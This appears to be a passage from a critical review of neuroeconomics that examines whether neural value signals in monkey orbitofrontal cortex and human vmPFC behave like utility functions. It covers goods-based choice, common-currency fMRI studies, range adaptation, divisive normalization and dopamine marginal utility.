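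Of the early results, menu invariance brings the neural signal closest to a utility function, which is also menu-invariant. But the experiment only swapped one juice for another and never offered three at once, so it doesn't show what happens when an option is added to the menu. Padoa-Schioppa later found that the cells rescale their firing when the range of values on offer changes, so the invariance does not hold across every change of context. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also note that carefully designed experiments can lead people to make intransitive choices, and they leave open how far menu invariance holds. If those choices also depend on OFC values, the values must sometimes depend on the menu.

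### Goods or actions

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also concluded that monkeys choose between juices rather than between eye movements, because OFC neurons fired in the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes. In Glimcher's early model, by contrast, a monkey that looks left to get grape juice is choosing to look left.

The recordings from the two regions are compatible. *Neuronal representations of value* describes both, with values attached to goods in the OFC and to locations or actions in the parietal cortex. Researchers disagree about which of these values the animal uses to decide. Padoa-Schioppa suspects that many value signals in movement areas arise after the decision. He points out that the electrical activity of a monkey's muscles also changes when it is about to earn a larger reward. Muscles don't make economic choices,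 so a value signal in a region that controls them may reflect only how the animal prepares to move. According to Petracca, he requires any neural evidence for the rival view to show activity that is genuinely motor, varies with subjective value, and does not come after the decision.

Glimcher's own laboratory tested the claim about the OFC. In *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Grattan and Glimcher (2014) had two monkeys look at lights in 81 positions to earn three different drinks, and recorded 84 neurons. More than half of the neurons fired differently depending on the drink. For each neuron, Grattan and Glimcher compared three models in which firing depended on the light's position with one in which it didn't, and concluded that the neurons were insensitive to the direction and size of the eye movement. However, most trials offered only one light, and the monkeys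 made too few choices for the experimenters to sort the neurons into Padoa-Schioppa's groups. The result confirms that these neurons don't respond to movements, but it provides less evidence about whether they encode value.

The case is harder when one reward takes more effort to obtain than another, because the choice then depends partly on the action. In *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019) had monkeys make long eye movements for some offers and short ones for others. Crosses marked the offers that required a short movement, and diamonds marked those that required a long one. The offers stayed on the screen for one second, and after another second, two dots showed where the monkey could look. Until then, the monkey knew how far it would have to move its eyes for each juice, but not in which direction.

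The monkeys mildly disliked the longer movement. Avoiding it was typically worth 0.17 units of juice B to one animal and 0.33 to the other. Some offer value cells combined the type of juice, its amount and the length of the movement. Neurons that encoded the outcome of the choice did so before the dots appeared, when the monkey could not yet plan the movement. In the same animals and task, *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports the reverse pattern in a neighbouring region often linked to effort, where neurons encoded the eye movement but did not appear to encode the value of the individual offers.

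Cai and Padoa-Schioppa show that monkeys can decide between goods even when the actions require different amounts of effort. The design largely forced them to do this, because any monkey that decided early had to do so without knowing which movement it would make. Petracca objects that choice and action are rarely this easy to separate outside the laboratory. Someone choosing a bottle of wine, for example, may pick up several and read the labels before deciding.

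The same experiment complicates the idea that OFC values belong to goods. Some cells tracked a particular juice, while others tracked whichever offer required the longer (or the shorter) movement. In studies by other laboratories, where targets differed only in position, OFC neurons encoded the chosen position. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that position was the identity of the option in those tasks. That is plausible, but it makes the good-based view harder to refute, because almost anything can then count as a good.

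In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found cell groups like those in monkeys, except that the mouse neurons encoded values by location. Livi and colleagues have since found that values attached to a juice appear first, in the upper layers of the mouse OFC, and values attached to a side appear later, in a deeper layer. They think the comparison takes place there. If so, the mouse brain values goods before it compares locations. Petracca reports that Glimcher has proposed a similar hybrid, in which a decision starts as a choice between goods and ends as a choice between actions.

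### Whether the cell groups are distinct

Assigning every neuron to the variable that fits it best produces groups whether or not the brain has any, because a neuron that responds a little to the offer and a little to the choice still gets put in one group or the other. Onken and colleagues therefore looked for groups before naming any variables. They treated each of 2,047 responses, from 1,008 monkey neurons, as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of offers and choice. An algorithm divided the points into clusters, and they then looked for variables that would have produced the same division. The points did form clusters, and the variables that best matched them were offer value, chosen value and chosen juice.

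In a more recent study of monkeys, however, cited by Livi and colleagues, Crimmins and colleagues found that most OFC neurons mix several variables, and that the population falls into distinct groups for some variables but not for others. Livi and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 9,347 neurons in mice, using as many of seven variables as were needed to explain each cell's activity. Of the 2,708 neurons that responded to the task, one variable was enough for 48%, and the other 52% required two or more. They warn against reading too much into these percentages because the variables are correlated. For example, a mouse tends to choose the side with the more valuable offer, so a neuron that encodes only the choice will also seem to encode the offer.

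Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, raise a different doubt. They gave monkeys a separate cue for each attribute of an option and tracked where the animals looked. OFC neurons encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. In the juice task, one set of squares shows both the type of juice and the amount, so the monkey takes in both together. The single value that offer value cells seem to encode may result partly from presenting the offers this way.

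The evidence on whether cells keep their roles is more favourable to the original scheme. In 2016 Padoa-Schioppa and his colleague Jue Xie reported an experiment in which they changed the pair of juices. According to WashU Medicine, a cell that had encoded an offer value then encoded the value of one of the new offers, and cells that had encoded the outcome of the choice continued to do so. Two neurons that had been associated with the same juice before the change were also associated with the same juice as each other afterwards. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a modelling paper from 2026, still starts from the three groups.

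Mixed neurons would be compatible with the modest realist claim, because a later circuit could recover an option's value from thousands of them by giving each the right weight. They would be a bigger problem for Wu and Glimcher's definition of subjective value as the mean firing rate of a specific population. If no population encoded value alone, any population's mean rate would also reflect other things. Researchers would then have to choose the weights themselves, probably by fitting them to the animal's choices, and the resulting quantity would look more like the constructivist's summary.

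### What the method can show

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that any practical measure of value requires a choice. If someone is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate ice cream and two scoops of vanilla, her choices show that the two are equally good to her, which no test of the ice cream could show. The value scale on which the experimenters plot firing rates therefore comes from the choices, and a correlation with that scale cannot by itself show that the scale existed before them. The neurons might have produced the choices, received a signal about a decision made elsewhere, or responded to the same tastes and thirst that led to the choices through a different pathway.

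The recordings are evidence against some of these possibilities. An offer value cell for juice A fires according to the amount of A offered even when the monkey chooses B, whereas a signal that only reported the decision would not contain the value of the rejected juice. The recordings also make it unlikely that the monkey chooses like the machine that looks up each pair of options in a table. An experimenter could fit the same S-shaped curve to the machine's choices if its table contained some random errors, and conclude that 1A = 2.4B, but would find no signal inside the machine that rose steadily with value. The monkey's brain does contain signals like this, which no constructivist account of utility would predict.

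The monkey's choices don't show how steadily value rises with volume. Padoa-Schioppa assumes that value increases in proportion to volume to get from a tie between 1A and 2.4B to the claim that 2A is worth 4.8B, and twice as much as 1A. If every value in the table were replaced by its square root, the ranking of the options would be the same and the monkey would make the same choices. The choices therefore neither require nor rule out the even spacing of the neurons' firing rates.

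*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a later study in which experimenters stimulated the region, acknowledges that behavioural measures cannot verify that choices rest on values. In the standard juice experiment, the firing rates and the value scale come from the same trials, so even a perfect match between them would not predict a choice that the experimenters had yet to see. Even without stimulation, researchers could make the order of events clearer by offering one juice at a time, estimating the rate of exchange between A and B from the neurons alone, and only then letting the monkey choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that value-like responses do occur in the OFC when an animal has nothing to choose between.

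## Whether one scale covers different kinds of reward in the human brain

A monkey that chooses between two juices needs a scale of value for juices. People also choose between a snack and a sum of money, or between money today and more money next month. Researchers have mostly used fMRI to look for a single scale of value, or "common currency", that covers all these choices.

### Money now and money later

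Even choices about money alone can be difficult when the larger sum arrives later. People differ greatly in how much they will give up to avoid waiting. In *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice* (2007), Kable and Glimcher compared how steeply each person discounted delayed money in their choices with the discounting in the same person's brain activity.

On every trial, a participant chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum later. The larger sum ranged from $20.25 to $110 and the delay from six hours to 180 days. Twelve volunteers first made these choices in three sessions outside the scanner, and Kable and Glimcher used the choices to estimate each person's discount rate, k, in the formula

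value today = amount / (1 + k × delay in days)

The most patient participant had a k of 0.0005, and the most impulsive had a k of 0.1189. The formula gives $40 in 30 days a present value of $39.41 for the patient participant and $8.76 for the impulsive one. For someone near the middle of the group, with a k of 0.0097, it was worth $30.98. Of these three, only the impulsive participant should have taken the immediate $20.

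Kable and Glimcher scanned ten of the twelve participants and left out the other two because their preferences were unstable, so the results apply to people whose choices already fitted a value function well. In these ten, activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex (an area further back on the brain's midline) rose with the value each participant placed on the delayed sum. This value predicted the activity better than the amount, the delay or the participant's choice did, and better overall than a value calculated with the same discount rate for everyone.

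Kable and Glimcher then estimated a second k for each person from brain activity alone. People with a higher k in their choices also tended to have a higher k in their brain activity, and the typical difference between the two was close to zero. But for this comparison they had selected voxels whose activity followed the values calculated from choices, which made a match likely. So they repeated it with voxels selected only for responding more to the largest sum than to the smallest, or more to the shortest delay than to the longest.

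The relationship was weaker in these voxels. It was statistically significant when Kable and Glimcher pooled the three regions (p = 0.03), but not in any one region. The pooled estimate left out six of the 30 combinations of person and region, five because no discount rate explained the activity and one because there were no suitable voxels. Kable and Glimcher illustrate the method with a participant whose match they call relatively close. This person's choices gave a k of 0.0042, and the three regions gave 0.0052, 0.0010 and 0.0099. At the k from the choices, $100 in 180 days is worth about $57 today. At those from the three regions, it is worth about $52, $85 and $36.

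The experiment also tested a theory that the brain has no single scale for immediate and delayed money. Other researchers had proposed that these three regions form an impulsive system that mainly values immediate rewards, while a more patient system elsewhere values delayed ones. Kable and Glimcher kept the immediate reward fixed at $20, yet activity in the three regions rose and fell with the delayed sum, so the regions do not respond only to immediate rewards. Activity also declined less steeply with delay than it should have in an impulsive system, although this difference was not significant in the independently selected voxels.

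Kable and Glimcher call their results "unambiguous evidence" that personal preferences are part of the neural mechanism of choice and not just an "as if" description. That claim is too strong for correlations in ten people. They also acknowledge that, because one offer was always $20, the experiment could not distinguish a region that encoded the value of the delayed sum from one that encoded the difference or the ratio between the two offers. *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value* reports that activity in the vmPFC rose with the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one, both when people chose between delayed sums and when they chose between risky ones. Such a signal represents delayed and risky rewards in similar terms, but it depends on the alternative to the chosen option.

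In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, participants discounted delayed food more steeply than delayed money, and a person's discount rate for money did not predict their rate for food (r = −0.09). Some brain regions, including part of the striatum, were more active when participants considered delayed money, and another was more active when they considered delayed food. These results rule out a single discount rate for all rewards, but they are compatible with a common currency, because the brain could calculate the values of delayed food and delayed money differently and still represent both on one scale.

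### What a common currency requires

In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues reported that activity in one area of the vmPFC rose with the value of money, snacks and non-food consumer goods. *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* found that the vmPFC areas where activity followed the value of expected juice partly overlapped with those where it followed the value of expected money. Results like these are a first step toward showing that the brain values different rewards in a common currency, but overlap alone isn't enough to show it.

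Suppose activity in a woman's vmPFC rises by 2 units for every dollar she is offered, and by 1 unit for every dollar that a meal is worth to her. A scan would show value signals for money and food in the same place. But $5 would produce 10 units of activity, and a meal worth $8 to her would produce 8. A circuit that selected the option with more activity would select the money, although she would rather have the meal.

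Dino Levy and Glimcher therefore proposed a stricter test, in which two offers that a person finds equally desirable must produce equal activity. A 2014 blog post about their 2012 review, both titled *The root of all value*, reports that only two experiments had come close to this test by then. In one, people traded money for time spent looking at attractive faces. In the other, published by Levy and Glimcher in 2011, people made safe and risky choices involving money and food. In both, the researchers calculated an exchange rate from the choices and found that brain activity correlated with it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a critical review of the idea that all values share a currency, places this signal in the rear part of the vmPFC and OFC.

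These two experiments are better evidence than overlapping scans because they compare the sizes of the signals as well as their locations. But the exchange rate implied by brain activity can correlate with the one implied by people's choices without being equal to it. If brain activity always implied that a snack was worth twice what the person would pay, the correlation across people would be perfect, but a circuit that relied on this activity would lead the person to buy far too many snacks.

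### Pooling the studies

Levy and Glimcher also combined the results of 13 fMRI studies. For each study, they took the voxel with the strongest value signal in the vmPFC or OFC and marked it on a picture of a standard brain. The marks fell close together even though the studies used different rewards and different ways of measuring preference. They concluded that a small part of this region tracks value on a common scale. But as *The root of all value* points out, every experiment included money among its rewards, so none tested whether people compare, say, food and social approval on the same scale.

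*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) is a much larger analysis, covering 206 studies with 3,857 participants. Of the 200 studies that reported more activity somewhere in the brain for more valuable outcomes, 112 (56%) found the increase in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that reported less activity for more valuable outcomes, 12 (16%) found the decrease there. Studies found a vmPFC signal more often when people were considering a decision (22 of 27) than when they received the outcome (72 of 140).

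Bartra and colleagues also compared money with rewards such as drinks, smells, music and attractive faces. About the same share of studies found signals in the vmPFC for money (46 of 82) as for the other rewards (17 of 33), and the locations of the signals did not differ detectably. Parts of the striatum responded more consistently to money. Only the vmPFC and the ventral striatum met all the conditions that Bartra and colleagues set for a general value signal, which included responding to both decisions and outcomes. In a third meta-analysis, the neuroeconomists John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also emphasized the vmPFC and the ventral striatum.

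The agreement makes it very unlikely that the vmPFC signal is a fluke of one laboratory or one type of reward. It is much weaker evidence for a common currency, because Bartra and colleagues counted where studies reported effects and ignored how large the effects were. They treated two findings as overlapping if both lay within the same sphere of 10-millimetre radius, a volume of about 4 cubic centimetres. They also compared money with other rewards only at the moment people received them. The results could easily look the same if the brain valued a drink on its own scale while the person was drinking it.

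The meta-analysis also cannot resolve a difference between brain scans and electrode recordings. Bartra and colleagues note that about as many single neurons seem to fire more slowly for better options as fire faster. In the vmPFC, however, scans overwhelmingly show increases. Equal numbers of the two types should largely cancel out in a scan, so perhaps one type is stronger or more common in this region of the human brain, or the signal reflects input from elsewhere.

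Some kinds of value are missing from all three analyses. *The root of all value* mentions people who claim to value some things so highly that no amount of anything else could make up for losing them. A parent might feel this way about a child's safety compared with money. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so if people really have them, experimenters should be able to detect a break in the scale in people's choices and perhaps in their brain activity. Some philosophers also claim that certain pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. No one had seriously tested that claim in this way when the post appeared.

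### Shared voxels and shared codes

Two signals can overlap in a brain scan even if they come from entirely different neurons. If cells that respond to the value of food were mixed with cells that respond to the value of money throughout the vmPFC, every voxel there would respond to both. To look for a closer connection, researchers use pattern decoding. They train a computer program called a classifier to recognize high-value items from the pattern of activity across neighbouring voxels, then test it on items of another kind. If a classifier trained only on snacks can also sort trinkets into high and low value, the patterns for the two must be alike.

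Two of Chib's co-authors worked on an experiment of this kind in 2013. Thirteen people bid up to €4 for an 80% chance of receiving a snack, a sum of money or a trinket. Rangel and Clithero's *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice* describes the type of auction used as a standard way to measure value separately from choices. The participant states the most she would pay, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the item at that price. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the item is worth to her.

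The experimenters first removed the average signal that earlier studies had relied on, so that the classifier had to use the remaining pattern. In an area on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, a classifier trained on any one of the three categories (food, trinkets or money) could tell high bids from low ones in the other two. Lower down, in the medial OFC, each pattern worked for only one category. The patterns for food were towards the back and those for trinkets towards the front, and the experimenters found no pattern specific to money. James Howard and colleagues reported a similar division in 2015 using the smells of appetizing foods. Patterns in the OFC reflected the value of a particular smell, while patterns in the vmPFC reflected value regardless of the smell.

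In the auction experiment, people who bid nothing did not have to press a button, so the classifier might have learned to recognize the movement. When the experimenters left out the zero bids, the shared pattern remained but was too weak to pass the stricter statistical threshold they had used for their main results. They also found the pattern in data from Chib's earlier experiment, where people pressed a button on every trial.

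Decoding gives better evidence of a shared code, but it still measures voxels rather than individual neurons. If food neurons and money neurons were mixed in the same proportions everywhere, but some voxels had more of both than others, a classifier trained on food would also work on money, even though the two groups of cells were entirely separate. A classifier that sorts items into high and low value also doesn't test whether a snack and a trinket that are each worth €2 to someone produce the same activity.

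A shared code may not be necessary. In the monkey OFC, different cells encode the offer values of grape juice and peppermint tea, but a later circuit can compare them if equal firing means equal value. The same could be true of food and money in people. Levy and Glimcher's stricter test is therefore closer to the realist's question than decoding is. A more direct version would record from single neurons in a patient with implanted electrodes while she values both kinds of reward.

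### Predicting choices from activity without choice

The constructivist can object that in most of these experiments, the activity is only a second record of the choices or bids researchers used to estimate the values. Researchers can address this objection by recording the activity first, without asking for a choice, and seeing whether it predicts what people choose later.

In 2011, Ifat Levy and colleagues tested whether brain activity recorded while people looked at items could predict their later choices between them. Webb, Levy and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Neural Random Utility* (2019). Twelve people lay in a scanner for about an hour and looked at 20 items, including CDs and lottery tickets. The experimenters measured the response to each item 11 times. Afterwards, participants chose between every pair of items twice. The original analysis ranked the items by the activity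 they produced in the medial prefrontal cortex, and predicted that a person would always choose the higher-ranked one.

These predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best, at 83%, for the items at opposite ends of the ranking, but each person has only one such pair, so that figure comes from about two dozen choices. A perfect ranking could have scored about 95%, because people changed their minds on only 9.3% of the pairs when they saw them again. In 2014, Smith and colleagues reached 61% with a statistical method that selected the most useful voxels, weighted them to fit some of a person's choices, and then predicted others.

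Both results count against the idea that the match between brain activity and value is only an artefact of fitting. Levy and colleagues' original ranking gives the clearer evidence, because it used none of the choices it predicted and the relevant brain regions had been located in a different group of people. Smith and colleagues needed choices to set the weights, but they tested those weights on choices they had not used in the fitting. In both studies, activity recorded before a choice predicted it, but only modestly. A constructivist could accept that looking at a CD prompts some feeling of liking that later influences the choice, but deny that the feeling comes in amounts that deserve to be called utility.

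Webb and colleagues addressed the question of amounts. If activity only ranked the items, the size of the gap between two items would not matter. In a random utility model, it does. The chance that a person chooses A over B is

Φ((average value of A − average value of B) / σ)

Here σ is the size of the random variation in the values, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When the values are equal, the person chooses A half the time and should change her mind on 50% of repeated pairs. When A's value is higher by one σ, she chooses it 84% of the time and should change her mind on 27%. When it is higher by two σ, she should change her mind on about 4%.

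People did switch less often when the difference in activity between two items was larger, and the size of the difference predicted choices better than the ranking did. This held in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, while activity in a control region did not predict choices. The economists Agranov and Ortoleva had found no such relationship between switching and differences in expected utility, which they estimated from people's choices between lotteries. Webb and colleagues' result suggests that the signal contains information about how much better one item is than another, and that it kept roughly the same scale over an hour of scanning and across items as different as CDs and lotteries. But the analysis pools all the pairs, so it doesn't show whether the signal predicted choices between a CD and a lottery as accurately as choices between two CDs.

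The model also predicted that when one item had produced more activity than the other, people would most often choose it both times, less often once, and least often never. But in the data, "never" was more common than "once". Webb and colleagues attributed this to errors in measuring the activity, which can make two nearly equal items look far apart or even reverse their order. When they added such errors to simulated choices, the same pattern appeared.

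The researchers estimate that measurement error accounted for more than 95% of the variation in their model, although they regard this as an upper limit. Correcting for it made the estimated effect of brain activity on choice about five times as strong, but the corrected signal still predicted some very easy decisions poorly. The lottery tickets all gave a 50% chance of winning, with prizes from $10 to $30, and participants always preferred a larger prize to the $10 one. But the corrected activity in the medial prefrontal cortex raised the predicted chance of choosing a larger prize by only about 10 percentage points.

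Scans might predict so little because of measurement error, in which case better instruments would help. For now, market data predict choices better. Webb and colleagues predicted about 65% of the choices from each item's price and average Amazon star rating, compared with 58% to 60% from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. Adding the brain activity to the price and rating raised accuracy to about 70%, so the scans contained information about the individual that the market data lacked. But a star rating averages other people's opinions, and these participants could have chosen as they did without ever seeing one, so a signal can predict choices quite well without causing them.

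## Whether the signals have the mathematical form of a utility function

An option's utility stays the same whatever else is on offer, but the firing rates of neurons that encode value depend on the range of amounts offered in a session. When three drops of grape juice is the most a monkey can get, a value-encoding cell in its orbitofrontal cortex responds to three drops by firing close to its maximum rate, but when the monkey can get up to ten drops, the same cell responds to three drops by firing well below that rate.

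### Range adaptation

Neuroscientists call this rescaling range adaptation. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, examine it in offer value cells, which track the value of one particular juice. When the offers of that juice start at zero, a cell's firing roughly follows

firing rate = baseline + R × (value of the offer / highest value on offer)

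where R is the largest increase the cell can produce. The slope of this line is R divided by the range of values. If the range doubles, each unit of value adds half as many spikes.

Each group of cells adapts to the range of values of its own juice, so the same firing rate can represent different values in different groups. Suppose the cells for juices A and B can all fire at between 0 and 50 spikes per second. In one session, offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 to the monkey, and offers of B are worth between 0 and 5 on the same scale. An offer of A worth 6 produces 50 × 6/10 = 30 spikes per second, and an offer of B worth 4 produces 50 × 4/5 = 40. A circuit that picked the higher firing rate would choose B, the worse offer.

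An experimenter could give a monkey with such a circuit almost any preference between two juices by changing the range of amounts offered. Rustichini and colleagues consider a session with up to two drops of juice A and up to five of juice B, in which the raw firing rates for 1A and 2.5B would be equal. If the experimenter then offered up to ten drops of B, the rate for 1A would instead equal the rate for 5B.

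To test whether this happens, they halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through each of 220 sessions. If the monkeys compared raw firing rates, the relative value of the two juices should have changed by a factor of two within a session. The average factor was 1.006, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The brain must therefore undo the adaptation somewhere between the offer value cells and the choice. Multiplying each group's firing by the range of its juice would be enough. In the example, A's 30 spikes would count for 30 × 10 = 300 and B's 40 for 40 × 5 = 200, which restores the ratio of 6 to 4. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the synapses from the offer value cells to the next neurons change strength in this way, but they infer this from the monkeys' stable choices and did not test it directly. They also suggest that slow adjustment at these synapses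 might explain why people's valuations sometimes drift toward an arbitrary number they have just seen.

Adaptation is useful even if the brain has to undo it later, because firing is noisy. Suppose a cell can fire up to 50 spikes per second. On a fixed scale that runs up to 100, each unit of value changes its firing rate by only half a spike per second. If today's offers only go up to 10, adaptation raises that to five, so the difference between two offers stands out better from the random variation in firing. Multiplying the fixed-scale cell's output afterwards wouldn't recover this precision. As this account predicts, the monkeys chose less consistently in sessions with wider ranges, although the correlations were moderate (−0.41 in one animal and −0.26 in the other).

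The monkeys took the worse offer on 8.7% of trials. The two offers were mostly close in value on those trials, so the monkeys lost only about 5% of the difference in value between perfect and random choices. Rustichini and colleagues estimated the benefit of adaptation by simulating monkeys with shallower choice curves. The loss rose to 15% when they halved the steepness and to 55% when they divided it by ten.

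Range adaptation fits poorly with Wu and Glimcher's definition of subjective value as a mean firing rate. By that definition, the subjective value of three drops of juice falls when the experimenter starts offering ten, even if the monkey would still trade the three drops for the same amount of the other juice. The raw rates also don't form a common currency, because 40 spikes from one group of cells can represent less value than 30 from another. A realist can reply that the relevant quantity is the rescaled input to the next stage, and the monkeys' steady preferences suggest that something like this exists. But the best-known value neurons would then carry only part of that quantity, and the rest would depend on the strength of synapses, which nobody measured in these experiments.

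The shape of the response varies less than its slope. Across 447 offer value responses, firing rose almost linearly with juice volume, with only a slight curve on average. In nearly all the sessions, at least one of the two juices came as a single drop whenever the monkey had a real choice. If one drop of juice A is worth two drops of juice B, and A is always offered as one drop, a cell for B needs to signal only whether there are more or fewer than two drops of B. A sudden step at two drops would do this better than the nearly straight line the cells showed. This makes it harder to explain the line as a by-product of the particular offers, but it doesn't show that the line matches the monkey's utility, because choices between juices don't establish whether value rises linearly with volume.

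### Dividing by the alternatives

Range adaptation depends on the offers an animal sees over a whole session. Another computation, divisive normalization, depends on the offers in front of it now. Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, trace the idea to research on vision. Cells in the retina encode the brightness of a spot relative to its surroundings, which is why black type on a newspaper looks black both in a dim room and in sunlight. In its simplest form, the same computation for values is

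response to option i = K × vᵢ / (σ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here vᵢ is the value of option i before the division, K is the maximum response, and σ is a constant that controls how quickly the response levels off. When σ is zero, the formula equals K times Dorris and Glimcher's relative desirability.

Let K be 100 spikes per second and σ be 2, and suppose that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. With only these two options, the denominator is 20, so A produces 50 spikes per second and B produces 40. Adding an option C worth 5 raises the denominator to 25, and the responses to A and B fall to 40 and 32. The response to A is still larger, but the difference has shrunk from 10 spikes per second to 8. If noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, A's signal exceeds B's 84% of the time without C and 79% of the time with it. Adding an option worth less than either A or B has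 therefore made the chooser slightly worse at telling them apart.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B to be the same on every menu that includes both. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is a different condition, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.) Webb, Glimcher and Louie argue that normalization nevertheless produces the fewest errors possible for a brain with a limited number of noisy neurons.

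Recordings support normalization more clearly in some regions than in others. *Reward-value based gain control* (Louie, Grattan and Glimcher, 2011) found that neurons in monkey LIP encode the value of an eye movement relative to the other available movements. LIP belongs to the choice stage of Glimcher's model, so a fixed utility could still exist at the valuation stage before it. But *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada, Louie and colleagues, 2018) found normalized signals in a valuation region too, when monkeys chose freely between lotteries. The same formula fitted poorly when only one option could earn a reward. These normalized signals contrast with Padoa-Schioppa's menu-invariant cells, which were in a more central part of the OFC.

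Evidence from behaviour is more contested. *Choice Set Effects* (Dean 2022) describes the design of an experiment that Louie, Glimcher and their colleague Mel Khaw published in 2013. Forty people bid on 30 snacks, and the experimenters used the bids to assign each snack a value. The participants then chose from sets of three, each with two fairly valuable snacks and a distractor that was usually less valuable. The more valuable the distractor, the less reliably people chose the better of the other two, as normalization predicts.

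In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to reproduce this result in two preregistered experiments, one of which copied the original procedure with materials from Louie. In the other, they tracked people's eyes and found that valuable distractors drew more looks, so they attributed the influence of a third option to attention. Webb, Glimcher and Louie responded that a model with normalization did fit the new data. Gluth and colleagues replied that this model didn't allow for an effect in the opposite direction. When they allowed for one, very few people in the eye-tracking experiment showed normalization in the predicted direction.

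Both effects may exist. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) reports that valuable distractors can make choices less or more accurate, depending on how hard the choice is. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) reports that a distractor did less harm when the other two options were more valuable. Normalization also predicts this, because the distractor then makes up a smaller share of the total value.

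*Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice* (Shen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the conflicting results to where the noise enters. Division shrinks noise that is already in the values along with the values, but not noise that enters afterwards. In simulations, a valuable third option improved choices when the noise came early and impaired them when it came late. The researchers then produced both effects in people, increasing early noise by making the options' values uncertain and late noise by adding time pressure. This makes the failed replication less damaging to normalization, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because an experimenter now needs to know how much of each kind of noise is present to predict even the direction of the effect.

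Divisive normalization may also be the wrong formula in some settings. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023), people learned the values of options from experience, and a model that rescales values by their range explained their choices better than divisive normalization did. The two formulas make different predictions when a middling third option is added, because it increases the sum of the values but doesn't change the range between the best and the worst.

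Normalization preserves the ranking of the options on a menu and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the example, the responses to A and B are 5 times their values when C is absent and 4 times when it is present. Within each menu, the responses are a positive multiple of v, and rescaling a utility function this way doesn't change what it represents. A realist might therefore compare adding C to switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

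The comparison fails because switching thermometers does not affect the weather, whereas the size of the unit can affect what the chooser does. If noise enters after the division, a smaller unit means more mistakes. In that case, no single firing rate can be the fixed utility of A. The values before the division could be fixed utilities. Webb, Glimcher and Louie treat them as fixed in their model, but "strongly suspect" that the brain also normalizes at other stages, including while it constructs those values. If so, each candidate for a fixed utility would depend on an earlier one. Some neuroscientists would rather say that cells with normalized firing rates encode a preference between options than the worth of each.

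Context also affects the values people report. Khaw, Glimcher and Louie, in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process* (2017), found that people valued an item less after seeing a run of more valuable ones. An economist who measured these people's utilities at different times would also have got different numbers. A neural signal that changed with those numbers would be tracking the people's valuations correctly, and the assumption that each person has one fixed utility function would be wrong.

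### A utility curve from gambles

None of this yet concerns utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which depends on choices under risk. Gambles can show whether the second half-millilitre of juice is worth as much to a monkey as the first, which choices between juices cannot. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured this in two monkeys and compared the results with the firing of the animals' dopamine neurons.

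They set the utility of 0.1 millilitres of blackcurrant juice at 0 and that of 1.2 millilitres at 1. Next they offered a gamble with an even chance of either amount, and varied a guaranteed alternative until the monkey chose each equally often. The guaranteed amount at that point is the gamble's certainty equivalent. On one day it was 0.76 millilitres. For a monkey that maximizes expected utility, that amount must have a utility of 0.5, because

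u(0.76) = ½ × u(0.1) + ½ × u(1.2) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1

Stauffer and colleagues then used 0.76 millilitres as a prize in two new gambles. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 has a utility of 0.25, and that of an even chance of 0.76 or 1.2 has a utility of 0.75. They repeated this procedure to fill in the curve between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres.

In both monkeys, the curve was S-shaped. It bent upwards for small amounts, where the monkeys preferred a gamble to receiving its average amount for certain, and downwards for large amounts, where they preferred the certain amount. Stauffer and colleagues used the curves to predict the certainty equivalents of 12 gambles that they had not used to draw them. The predictions were good, and remained so after the experimenters controlled for each gamble's average amount of juice. The bends in the curve therefore helped predict the monkeys'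 choices.

If dopamine responses reflected the difference between actual and expected reward in millilitres, an extra 0.15 millilitres should always produce the same response. If they reflected the difference in utility, the response should depend on the slope of the utility curve, which economists call marginal utility. The experimenters recorded 83 neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles without making any choice. The gambles gave even chances of 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2, so the larger amount was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average.

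The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the win in the middle gamble, where the curve was steepest, as to the wins in the other two. Relative to normal variation in firing, the effect sizes were 0.7, 1.4 and 0.6. The experimenters also recorded 37 other neurons while giving the monkeys juice at unpredictable times. The expected reward at any such time was close to zero, so the response should have followed the utility curve itself. It followed the curve closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 across juice amounts in the two monkeys.

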